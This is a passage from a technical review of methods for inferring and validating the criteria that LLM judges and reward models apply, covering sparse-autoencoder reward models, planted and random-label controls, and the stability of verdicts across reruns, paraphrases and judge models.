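Early work on reward models did intervene on their features. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post, describes removing individual features from a model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and measuring the reward again. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one reply's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The reward fell when a reply included web addresses and rose when it told users they were right. A commenter counted 940 training pairs in which only the rejected reply contained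 "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred one did, which probably explains the penalty. The features didn't account for all the differences in reward, and the model was weak even for its time. Another commenter asked whether the method worked better than reading high-scoring replies and testing guesses about them, but the post doesn't compare the two.

SARM makes the features part of the scoring formula. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the activations at the ends of sentences in ordinary web text. They discarded the later layers and calculated the reward directly from the features:

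$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at the end of the response, and $w_i$ is its weight. They then trained the weights and the earlier layers on human preferences, keeping the autoencoder fixed. The difference between two responses' rewards is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, as in the logistic formula for the caring judge. But here the model itself uses these weights, so nobody has to estimate them.

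GPT-4o named the features after reading passages that activated them. Here are some of the features, with their weights multiplied by 10,000:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

The features' names are only approximate, although their weights are exact. GPT-4o described the pattern in each feature's passages and, in the same answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well the passages fitted it. This is a weaker check than that of Movva and colleagues, who tested each description on new pairs. The passages for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar, and advice to live frugally and use aliases. One of the passages for "ethical considerations" is an offer to answer further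 questions. If this feature responds to polite closing lines, its positive weight may have little to do with ethics.

The researchers also changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Rewards for safe answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for other answers hardly changed. Changing a weight can affect only the responses that activate the feature, so this result confirms that the feature is active mainly on safe answers. The result doesn't show which property of those answers activates it.

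Readable features didn't make the reward model less accurate. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a similar conventional model. Replacing the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is harder to interpret. It leaves the language model unchanged and selects 128 features more often active on preferred responses and 128 more often active on rejected ones. It measures how strongly the activations point in each feature's direction, then passes the 256 measurements to a small neural network that produces the score. Because the network can combine the measurements in complicated ways, no feature has a single weight.

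The feature names came from Neuronpedia. The researchers say that four of the top ten features for a truthfulness dataset relate to judging whether statements are correct. One is "WRONG, untrue remarks", but another is "Concluding or summarizing statements", which has no obvious connection with truth. The choice of features made little difference to accuracy. On three datasets, the model was 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% accurate with the selected features, and 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% accurate with random directions. The names of the selected features therefore explain very little of the model's accuracy.

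*SAFER* (2025) used an autoencoder to find safety features in an existing reward model. To test these features, it used them to choose which training data to corrupt or clean.

All these models learned from preference data, and none had to interpret a vague instruction. A researcher could train a model like SARM on the caring judge's verdicts and read its weights. Those weights would describe this second model, so they would be informative about the judge only if the two agreed on new pairs and responded to edits in the same way.

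### Closed judges and a missing experiment

Only a closed model's provider, or someone it gives access to, can use these internal methods on the model, because outsiders get text and sometimes probabilities but no activations. Outsiders can still use sparse autoencoders to analyse embeddings of the responses, as Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) did for GPT-5.1's preferences in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, but the features then describe the texts and not the judge's computation. Probing an open model that gives similar verdicts doesn't show how the closed model reaches its own, since different computations can produce similar verdicts.

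No published study appears to have compared a judge's activations under a vague instruction with those under a spelled-out one. In the closest work, Haldar and colleagues compared different criteria but used a fixed prompt template, and Feldhus and colleagues varied the output format.

The experiment would take fairly little work with an open judge. The researcher would run the same pairs under "choose the more caring reply", "choose the better reply" and "choose the reply that names the person's feelings", with a few rewordings of each. The annotator's labels would stay the same, which avoids the problem with the expert ratings. The researcher would then train a sympathy probe on activations from all three instructions, remove the probe's direction from the activations and count how many verdicts changed.

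Suppose removing the direction changes 30% of verdicts under the spelled-out directive, 24% under "more caring" and 10% under "better", while removing a random direction changes 3% under each. The judge would then depend on sympathy almost as much when asked for caring as when told to look for sympathy, and much more than it does by default, under "better". If "more caring" and the spelled-out directive produced the same winners but removing the direction mattered only under the spelled-out directive, the judge would probably be judging caring in some other way, perhaps by detecting stock phrases.

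The wording of the directives could distort the comparison. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that a classifier could predict judges' outputs better than chance from the rubric text alone. Subtracting the activations for one display order from those for the other should cancel much of this effect. Another control is a spelled-out directive of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the number of commas.

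The position of the directive also matters, because most language models process text from left to right. A directive placed after the replies can't affect the activations at the words of the replies. If sympathy becomes easier to detect at those words when the directive comes first, the word "caring" has changed how the judge reads the replies as well as how it chooses between them.

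## Checking that the recovered rubric is the right one

Suppose one researcher concludes that the caring judge picks the reply that acknowledges the person's feelings, and another concludes that it picks the longer reply. The two rules choose the same winner on 90% of pairs. In fact the judge follows the feelings rule 85% of the time, whatever the lengths of the replies. The feelings rule then matches 85% of its verdicts, and the length rule matches

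$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.78$$

or 78%. Anyone who had tested only the length rule would probably have been satisfied with that figure. On the 10% of pairs where the rules conflict, the feelings rule is right 85% of the time and the length rule 15%.

The verdicts fit several rubrics, and overall agreement barely distinguishes between them. Statisticians call this problem under-determination. Higher agreement also doesn't guarantee more accurate weights, as Cao and colleagues found when they tried rubric prompting with one judge.

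### Testing where the rubrics disagree

Only about ten in 100 ordinary pairs help to choose between the feelings rule and the length rule, though the other 90 take just as much work to judge. Ten are usually enough, because a judge that follows the feelings rule 85% of the time will agree with it on at least six of them in 99% of such tests.

Conflicting pairs are easy to find because the researcher can apply both rules to a large pool of replies before running the judge. If the pool contains too few, a model can write brief sympathetic replies and long cold ones. If the judge's verdicts match the feelings rule on, say, 60% of the conflicting pairs, the judge may be rewarding both attributes, or its verdicts on those pairs may be noisy. The overall agreement figure should still come from a random sample.

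A recovered rubric can beat the length rule even if the judge is applying some other rule that nobody has tested. The comparison should therefore include the strongest alternatives available, such as the best rubric from a different recovery method and a model told only to "choose the more caring reply".

Edits provide a similar test, because a rubric predicts which changes to a reply will alter the verdict. Chen and colleagues tried edits that should and shouldn't alter it on seven judges deciding whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were 12 percentage points better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim ("all basins" instead of "this basin") than when it made the claim more certain. A recovered criterion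 called "penalises overclaiming" would hide that difference.

### Planting a known rubric

A researcher can also test the recovery method on a judge whose rubric is already known. Inverse Constitutional AI's tests with invented rules and Plunkett and colleagues' fine-tuning on random weights both did this. For the caring judge, the check has four steps:

1. A colleague writes a rubric, say 1.2 for acknowledging feelings, −0.5 for hedging and 0 for length, and hides it from the analyst.
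2. The colleague produces verdicts that follow this rubric, on the same pairs as the real study.
3. The analyst runs the whole recovery, including the choice of attributes.
4. They compare the result with the planted rubric.

A program can produce the verdicts by putting the weights into the logistic formula and drawing each winner with the resulting probability. The true weights are then certain, but the test is too easy if the program and the analyst use the same attribute readings, so the colleague should use readings from a different annotator. Alternatively, a language model can judge the pairs with the planted rubric in its prompt. This is closer to the real task, but the model may not follow the rubric, as the test with reversed medical criteria showed. If recovery works with the program but fails with the prompted model, a likely cause is that the model didn't follow the rubric.

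If the analyst recovers 0.9 for feelings and 0.3 for length, the method has given length more weight than the planted rubric does. A weight of 0.3 on length in the real study is then very weak evidence that the judge uses length. It helps to plant several rubrics, including one with a criterion that isn't on the analyst's list, such as mentioning a day of the week. If the method reports this criterion as "gives concrete advice", the analyst learns how it describes missing criteria. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a planted rubric is probably simpler than the way a model applies the word "caring".

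Known verdicts can also show that a statistic is misleading. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short answers against ten-item checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts, which looks mediocre, but it was only 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The same could happen to any score for a recovered rubric, so the score needs to be compared with what a planted rubric achieves on the same pairs.

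### Running the method on random verdicts

The opposite check uses verdicts that follow no rubric. The researcher keeps the same pairs, picks each winner at random and repeats the recovery. The recovered rubric should agree with the random verdicts on close to 50% of held-out pairs. If agreement is consistently higher, information about the held-out pairs has probably leaked into the fitting.

Repeating the fit with shuffled labels a few hundred times shows how large a weight can arise by chance. With 400 pairs and 20 unrelated attributes that differ in every pair, about one shuffled run in twenty would produce at least one weight beyond 0.3 in either direction. A weight of 0.2 fitted to the real labels in the same design could easily be noise. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also uses shuffled labels, in a study of models' explanations, to see whether the fitting procedure alone can produce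 the effect.

A written rubric also needs to be compared with one written from random verdicts, because a language model that has to explain why certain replies won will usually find reasons, even if the winners were picked at random. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, describes a similar test in which researchers train a model on randomised labels and check that its explanations differ from those of a properly trained model. If the rubric from random verdicts and the rubric from the judge's verdicts both list clarity, specificity and empathy, the wording probably came from the model that wrote the rubrics.

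In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, first names or invented city names, where no answer is correct, and measured which features the winners had. As a check, they compared the results with those from a random ranking of the items, in which the higher-ranked item won each pair. A random ranking imitates a judge better than separate coin flips do, because an item that ranks high tends to win all its pairs.

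Of roughly 80 results for random rankings of names and numbers, six were marked statistically significant. None of the six is far enough from 50% to survive the correction for 183 tests that the paper describes, so the marks appear to be uncorrected, and chance alone would produce about four. In one random ranking, names with soft, rounded "bouba" sounds won 58% of the time, which is within the 53–62% range for the real models.

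The five models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all chose between the same names. All five also favored names popular with recent parents, and if those names happened to contain softer sounds, every model would have appeared to favor those sounds. The preference for softer sounds also appeared with the invented cities, which is better evidence that it is real.

Methods based on the model's internals need a different control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects in standard analyses.

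### How much the judge's own scores explain

If a judge scores each criterion as well as giving an overall verdict, a researcher can check whether the scores account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence. They fit a regression that predicts the overall score from the criterion scores, then calculate the share of variation it explains:

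$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall score in judgement $i$, $\hat{o}_i$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar{o}$ is the average overall score. A value of 1 means the criterion scores explain all the variation, and 0 means they explain none. The researchers tried a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and kept the higher value. The flexible formula added only 0.02 to 0.04.

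Four judges compared chatbots' answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard Auto with a baseline model's answers. In a single response, each judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
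| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

These results are the source of the 0.10 to 0.74 range that *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) quotes for how faithfully judges follow their stated criteria. All four judges are old, so the range isn't a guide to current models.

A low value means that no single formula of this kind turns the judge's criterion scores into its verdicts. The judge may be using a criterion that isn't on the list, but there are other possible explanations. Judges were prompted to consider how to weight the criteria for each task, and one fixed set of weights would be a poor fit for a judge that did so. The software also failed to extract 13–17% of DeepSeek's criterion scores in two of the settings, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's, and counted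 them as ties. Random variation lowers the value too. If the overall scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.4, stable criteria can explain only about 40% of the variation in either run.

Even if the criterion scores predict the verdict well, the criteria may not have caused it, because a halo effect can also make the scores predictive. The regression also couldn't have identified which criteria mattered, because most of the criteria in this study had correlations above 0.93 with each other.

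The share of variation that the criteria explain also depends on whether the analysis uses individual verdicts or combines them. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of chatbots, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. A recovered rubric could therefore reproduce a leaderboard almost perfectly while missing most of what decides individual comparisons.

A vague directive gives the judge no stated rubric, but the researcher can still have the judge score the recovered criteria in separate calls and calculate the same $R^2$. This check is also worth running on the control directive, to see whether the criteria describe only the judge's default taste.

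### Ruling out unlikely criteria in advance

A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes, although Brown also comes first alphabetically. People dismiss the alphabetical explanation without thinking, but a standard preference model doesn't rule it out. *From Weights to Words*, which gives this example, proposes limiting the model to factors that could plausibly be reasons.

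The method has a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. It then finds the direction in the embeddings for each dimension. An embedding in this study has 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices can't determine that many weights, but they can provide useful information about ten weights.

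The researchers tested this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Using ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised prediction accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Ten principal components, which have no names, predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas.

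Some participants could also correct the model's inferences about them. After each choice, they saw its inferences on three dimensions. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its rating on a five-level scale. The table shows how many percentage points their edits added to the accuracy of the named dimensions alone.

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
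| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the rating | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, people preferred the profile that included their edits, even in the film group whose edits didn't improve the predictions. A person's approval of a rubric is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate.

A researcher could show the caring judge its inferred rubric, ask for corrections, and keep only those that improve predictions on new pairs. But a rubric limited to sensible reasons would leave out influences such as display order and date labels, so the researcher should add those by hand.

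### When the order of the labels decides the result

Suppose a researcher uses a program to sort 1,000 of the caring judge's verdicts by the reason the winner won. In 500 pairs the winner was both more sympathetic and longer, in 250 it was only more sympathetic, in 150 it was only longer, and in 100 it was neither. If the program counts each win under the first reason it finds, checking for sympathy first will attribute 750 wins to sympathy and 150 to length. Checking for length first will attribute 650 to length and 250 to sympathy.

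*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) reports this problem in its own analysis of how 12 models fail at mathematics in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5 checked each wrong solution for evidence of several kinds of failure, and a program then assigned one label by testing the categories in a fixed order. The most common label for every model was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. But 50.1% of the failures contained evidence for more than one category. Swapping the order of two tests changed the top category for 11 of the 12 models, and the share labelled compositional collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% across the six possible orders.

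The labelling model's instructions also mattered. Claude and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.93) but barely agreed on collapse (0.09). Two sets of native speakers reached 0.66 with each other on collapse, so people could apply the category with some consistency. When Beesetty gave Claude the instructions he had written for people, its agreement with the second set rose to 0.64. A model that records which reply is "warmer" could have the same problem, and the resulting weights would then partly reflect that model's prompt.

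Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. Claude reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did overall, but 1.17 times as often when one group of two problems was excluded. The Bengali and Chinese versions of those problems were missing the words saying that some puppies had spots, so models that correctly solved the text as written got the wrong answer. Beesetty found the error by reading the cases where Claude and the people disagreed most.

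For a rubric, the researcher can fix this by letting each verdict have several labels and reporting how often each applies. If the analysis needs a single label per verdict, the researcher should repeat the analysis with every order of the tests and report the range of results.

### A checklist for accepting a rubric

A rubric that fails some of these tests may still be good enough to predict verdicts on similar pairs. To accept it as a description of the judge's criteria, a researcher should be able to confirm that:

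- it predicts verdicts on a random held-out sample nearly as well as the judge's own consistency allows;
- where it conflicts with length, display order or the best rival rubric, the judge usually sides with it;
- it explains the verdicts that differ between the directive and the control;
- editing a criterion changes verdicts in the predicted direction, and editing anything else rarely does;
- the same method recovers planted rubrics from the same pairs;
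- random verdicts give about 50% agreement and no weights as large as the reported ones;
- the main criteria stay the same when the order of the labels or the annotator's prompt changes;
- someone has read the pairs it gets wrong and found no obvious missing criterion.

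## How stable the criteria are across wordings, reruns and models

A rubric that passes every check on that list still describes only the criteria one model applies under one prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* treats the model and its prompt together as "the judge". A researcher who has recovered the criteria behind "choose the more caring reply" may want to know whether they would stay the same after a rerun of the same setup, or with a paraphrase such as "choose the reply that shows more care", a new output format or context, or a different judge model. This section starts with reruns because the noise they reveal also affects every other comparison.

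### Rerunning the same judge

Yorke measured the noise in October 2026 using 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with one fixed answer to each prompt from each of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. A fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero judged each pair of answers in both orders. Yorke averaged the two verdicts to score the pair as a win for one of the models or a tie.

Yorke varied the criteria (Arena-Hard's own or a set that put accuracy first), whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or returned only a label, and whether the prompt described the task as coding assistance. Of the eight resulting setups, Yorke ran the default three times and the others twice, for 17 runs on the same day.

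Rerunning the default setup changed 21.2% of the outcomes but moved the average score by only about one point out of 100, because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. The 21.2% figure is the better measure of noise, because the 26.4% also includes the effects of changing the instructions and can only fall as runs are added.

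Most of the changes were in close calls. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge favoured one answer. Rerunning the judge changed 43.4% of outcomes where that run had found a tie, but only about 5% where it had found the strongest preference. The judge reversed its preference on only 2.0% of prompts, and the other changes were moves into or out of a tie. Yorke can't tell whether the unstable pairs are ambiguous or the judge is erratic on them, since both would produce the same pattern.

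Anyone could check the answers to one programming question by running the code. One program failed all three of the question's examples, and the other passed them all. In an earlier experiment in May, the default setup gave a decisive win to the program that failed. The accuracy-first criteria picked the working program, but so did the default setup when it was rerun in August, so the changed verdict is not clear evidence that the new criteria helped.

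In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found much less noise. Four judges compared ten models' answers with fixed reference answers, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark. It was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, but about 40% among the pairs on which that judge's verdict changed at least once.

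Yorke suggests that output format may explain much of the gap between the two studies, because only 2.0–7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun when the judges gave just a label. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict. The choice of models probably matters more, since Yorke deliberately picked two that were almost evenly matched. Ayyagari warns that the cloud service may have reused some stored responses, which would make the judges look more consistent than they were.

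### Subtracting the noise

When Yorke replaced the default criteria with the accuracy-first ones, 26.9% of outcomes changed. Many of them would have changed anyway. The correction is to subtract the average test-retest disagreement of the two setups, meaning the share of outcomes that change when each runs again unchanged. That share was 21.2% for the default setup and 19.3% for the accuracy-first one, so

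$$\text{excess} = 26.9 - \frac{21.2 + 19.3}{2} \approx 6.7$$

percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 9.1. The average score moved by only half a point. Here are the results for four of the setups, in per cent:

| Change from the default setup | Outcomes that differ | New setup's test-retest disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | 23.3 | 17.7 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy-first criteria | 26.9 | 19.3 | 6.7 |
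| Label only | 41.6 | 5.6 | 28.2 |
| Accuracy-first criteria, label only | 46.6 | 2.0 | 35.0 |

The excess is easiest to interpret when there are only two possible outcomes. If one setup chooses reply A with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the expected excess for that pair is $(p-q)^2$. An excess of 6.7 points could mean that about 7% of pairs reversed completely, or that the probability shifted by 26 points on every pair. Small shifts produce very little excess. If a paraphrase raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 60%, the excess is one point.

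A change in the judge's consistency also produces an excess, even if the judge favours the same reply throughout. For example, a judge that chooses A 70% of the time under one wording and every time under another has an excess of nine points. This matters for the label-only rows because those setups were far more consistent than the default. Three quarters of the differences between the plain label-only setup and the default were also moves into a tie, so they don't show that the judge began to favour different replies. The accuracy-first criteria did change some preferences, reversing the winner on 5.1% of prompts, 3.3 points more than reruns did.

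### Stable verdicts and stable criteria

The criteria can change even when the excess is close to zero. Suppose that under one wording the caring judge has a weight of 1.2 on acknowledging feelings and 0.1 on length, and that a paraphrase swaps the two weights, making length the main criterion. If the more sympathetic reply is also the longer one in 95% of pairs, the judge chooses it 79% of the time in those pairs under either wording. In the other 5%, the paraphrase lowers the sympathetic reply's chance of winning from 75% to 25%. The excess is therefore $0.05 \times 0.5^2$, or about 1.3 points.

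Verdicts can also vary while the criteria stay the same. In the pair about the brother who won't answer his sister's calls, one set of weights gave reply A a 57% chance of winning. Two independent runs with those weights would disagree 49% of the time. A judge can also be stable because it is insensitive, as with Chen and colleagues' judges, whose verdicts stayed the same after most edits, whether or not the edits should have mattered.

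To test whether the criteria are stable, a researcher has to refit the weights under each condition. The pairs go into two random halves, split by message. The researcher fits the weights for wording A on one half and for wording B on the other, and calculates their correlation, $r_{AB}$. Fitting wording A on both halves gives $r_{AA}$, which measures how well the weights reproduce when the wording stays the same, and $r_{BB}$ does the same for wording B. The estimated correlation between the underlying weights is

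$$r = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

If $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are both 0.90 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.72, then $r$ is 0.80, and the paraphrase has probably changed the criteria. If $r_{AB}$ is also about 0.90, there is no sign of a change. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so it doesn't fall when one setup is merely more consistent than the other. But a large change in one weight out of thirty may barely lower it, so the researcher should also report the difference for each criterion, with its margin of error.

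### Paraphrases

Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt their JudgeSense benchmark to separate the effect of wording from noise. It has 880 items, and 25 judges evaluated each one twice under each of two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is how much less often a judge agrees with itself across the two wordings than across two runs of the same prompt.

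| Task | Average cost of rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, so 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could be confident only for coherence and accuracy that the loss from rewording exceeded two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. They also had no independent check that the two wordings in each pair meant the same thing, although they published all the wordings so that readers can compare them.

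The large figure for coherence comes mostly from its scale. When the researchers converted the five ratings to "high" or "low", that figure fell by about 59%, to 7.4 points. A small shift in the judge's assessment can lower a rating from 4 to 3 without changing which of two replies the judge chooses. Pairwise verdicts on caring should therefore change less than ratings do, but some of that stability may come from the answer format hiding real shifts.

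Rewording can also affect whether the judge answers. One Claude Sonnet judge refused about a quarter of its calls on the relevance task, which used medical documents about COVID-19, while most other judges refused none. Many evaluation programs would count a refusal as an unreadable answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately and leave them out of the agreement score, because counting two refusals as agreement would give a perfect score to a judge that refused everything. For the caring judge, refusals would probably be most common on messages about abuse or self-harm. A rubric fitted only to the remaining verdicts could then miss the criteria that matter most in those conversations.

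### Formats and contexts

A change of context can make a judge look less sensitive to wording when it has only become noisier. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent harness (software that runs a model as an agent) that sent it items in batches of fifty. On coherence, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured loss of agreement from rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because a judge whose answers already vary on identical prompts has less agreement to lose. The researchers therefore don't interpret the loss from rewording when agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

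Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested a wider range of formats. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. A typical judge's average rating was within 0.11 points of the human average on a seven-point scale. The same models, again with three levels of prompt detail, marked 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect and were right 96.5% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because most of the reference labels came from the judges' majority vote. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that AI judges are "broadly trustworthy in aggregate", which seems fair for averages.

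Changing only the rating scale still moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the large shifts came from a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. The detailed prompts that made judges less lenient changed the kind of mistakes the judges made but hardly changed their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

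The study didn't repeat any runs with the same settings, so the differences it reports include an unknown amount of noise. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, changing the level of prompt detail changed 17.5% of verdicts. Changing how much the model reasoned had no significant effect overall, but 13.5% of the verdicts on those answers still changed. If 13.5% is roughly the noise level, prompt detail accounted for only a few percentage points.

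### Judge models

Changing the judge model has a larger effect. On the same 47 answers, judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. In Yorke's May experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the average score by only 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Yorke ran Gemini only once, so some of that difference may come from Gemini's own variation between runs.

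Ayyagari found that differences between judges can also affect rankings. Of 15 expected wins by one chatbot over another, 12 held in every rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge. Even two versions of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, disagreed about the order of roughly five of the 45 possible pairs of chatbots on Arena-Hard.

These results only show changes in verdicts. The direct evidence that criteria differ between models comes from Cao and colleagues' study, where different judges' weights had an average correlation of 0.61. Correcting for the imperfect reliability of the weights raises this only to between 0.62 and 0.67. A rubric recovered from one judge is therefore a poor guide to another judge's priorities, even if both are given the same instruction.

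### Moral and legal words

Judges may interpret words like "caring", which leave more for them to decide, less consistently than words like "accurate". Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest this. People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, and the judges' toxicity ratings also varied more with the setup. Changing one part of the setup moved the average rating by more than 0.2 points in 28% of toxicity comparisons and 3% of sentiment comparisons. However, much of that gap came from the −3 to 3 scale.

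*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether 16 models agreed with statements about moral dilemmas, such as "He should rob the store", about a father who can't afford his daughter's surgery, and then changed "should" to "should not". A model that agrees with one statement ought to disagree with the other. If disagreeing with "should not" counts as supporting the action, four small open models supported the proposed actions 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". Support from US commercial models rose from 25% to 34% on average, but from 40% to 98% in the robbery case. Agreement between models fell from 73% to 59%.

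In their raw answers, the small models agreed with "should" statements 24% of the time and with "should not" statements 23% of the time. They rejected about three quarters of the statements in either wording, which looks more like a habit of answering "disagree" or a failure to process "not" than a change of moral view. The instability persisted at temperature zero, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

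The forced choice also exaggerated the models' support. People read 198 of the answers and found that 39 of the 102 counted as support did not support the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's own reasoning was against it. These results suggest caution in testing the caring judge by asking for the less caring reply. If its choices don't reverse, the judge may have a stable idea of caring but have mishandled the word "less".

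Legal disputes often depend on what a vague word means. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covers "accessories" in a car, and the model has to say whether ordinary speakers would count a damaged GPS device as one. The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding "not", or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgement all nine times. The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", where someone rephrases the question until a model gives the ruling they want.

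That result is less worrying when broken down by question form and model. Four of the nine forms, three of them involving disagreement or negation, produced about two thirds of the minority answers. Without those four, about a third of the combinations were unanimous. The models were also old, none was a reasoning model, and one was GPT-2. GPT-4 gave the same judgement in at least eight of the nine forms for 68 of the 138 scenarios. On the plain yes-or-no question, its probabilities could be used to predict the majority view among people 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". GPT-4 evidently interpreted "accessory" fairly sensibly, but the form of the question could still override that interpretation.

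The moral and legal studies both show that judgements about vague or moral matters can depend on the form of the question. Neither study included a matching set of precise questions, so they don't show how much of the instability comes from the vagueness.

### One blurred rubric or several

A judge asked to assess caring may have a single rubric that it applies with some noise in each run. Paraphrases would then change verdicts mainly on close calls, and averaging over several wordings would give a better estimate of the rubric. Alternatively, the model may have no fixed rubric until the prompt supplies one. "More caring", "kinder" and "shows more care" would then each produce a somewhat different rubric, and the average might not describe any of them.

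Noise accounts for about three quarters of the outcomes that changed under Yorke's accuracy-first criteria, even though those criteria were meant to change the verdicts. But noise can't explain the results from JudgeSense, where paraphrases changed more verdicts than repeats did. Across Yorke's seven alternative setups, outcomes changed about ten points more often than expected from reruns, even where the default preference was strongest, though four of those setups also removed the reasoning.

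*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions substantially reduced the variation between prompts when judges rated dialogue. This hints that the variation is partly due to vagueness, as judges may fill the gaps in a short instruction differently depending on its wording. The result could also arise if detailed instructions just make judges more consistent in general.

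None of these studies refitted a judge's weights for each paraphrase, so they can't establish whether its criteria are stable across wordings. A direct test would run four close paraphrases of "choose the more caring reply" twice each on the same 2,000 pairs, along with four paraphrases of the control, "choose the better reply".

A single rubric would be the better explanation if the weights correlated almost as strongly between paraphrases as within one, and if weights fitted to one paraphrase predicted the verdicts under another on new pairs as well as the second paraphrase's own weights did. If the judge instead repeatedly gave more weight to acknowledging feelings and less to concrete steps under "kinder" than under "more caring", including on pairs with a clear winner, that would favour the view that the wording helps create the rubric. The two wordings may also differ in meaning for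 people, so it would help to have people judge some of the same pairs under both. If their choices shift in the same way, the judge is responding to a real difference between the words.

If the judge has a single blurred rubric, a developer can combine verdicts from several paraphrases in one fit, and the result should still apply after someone edits the prompt. If the wording helps create the rubric, the recovered criteria apply only to the exact prompt that produced them, and the developer needs to refit the weights whenever that prompt changes.

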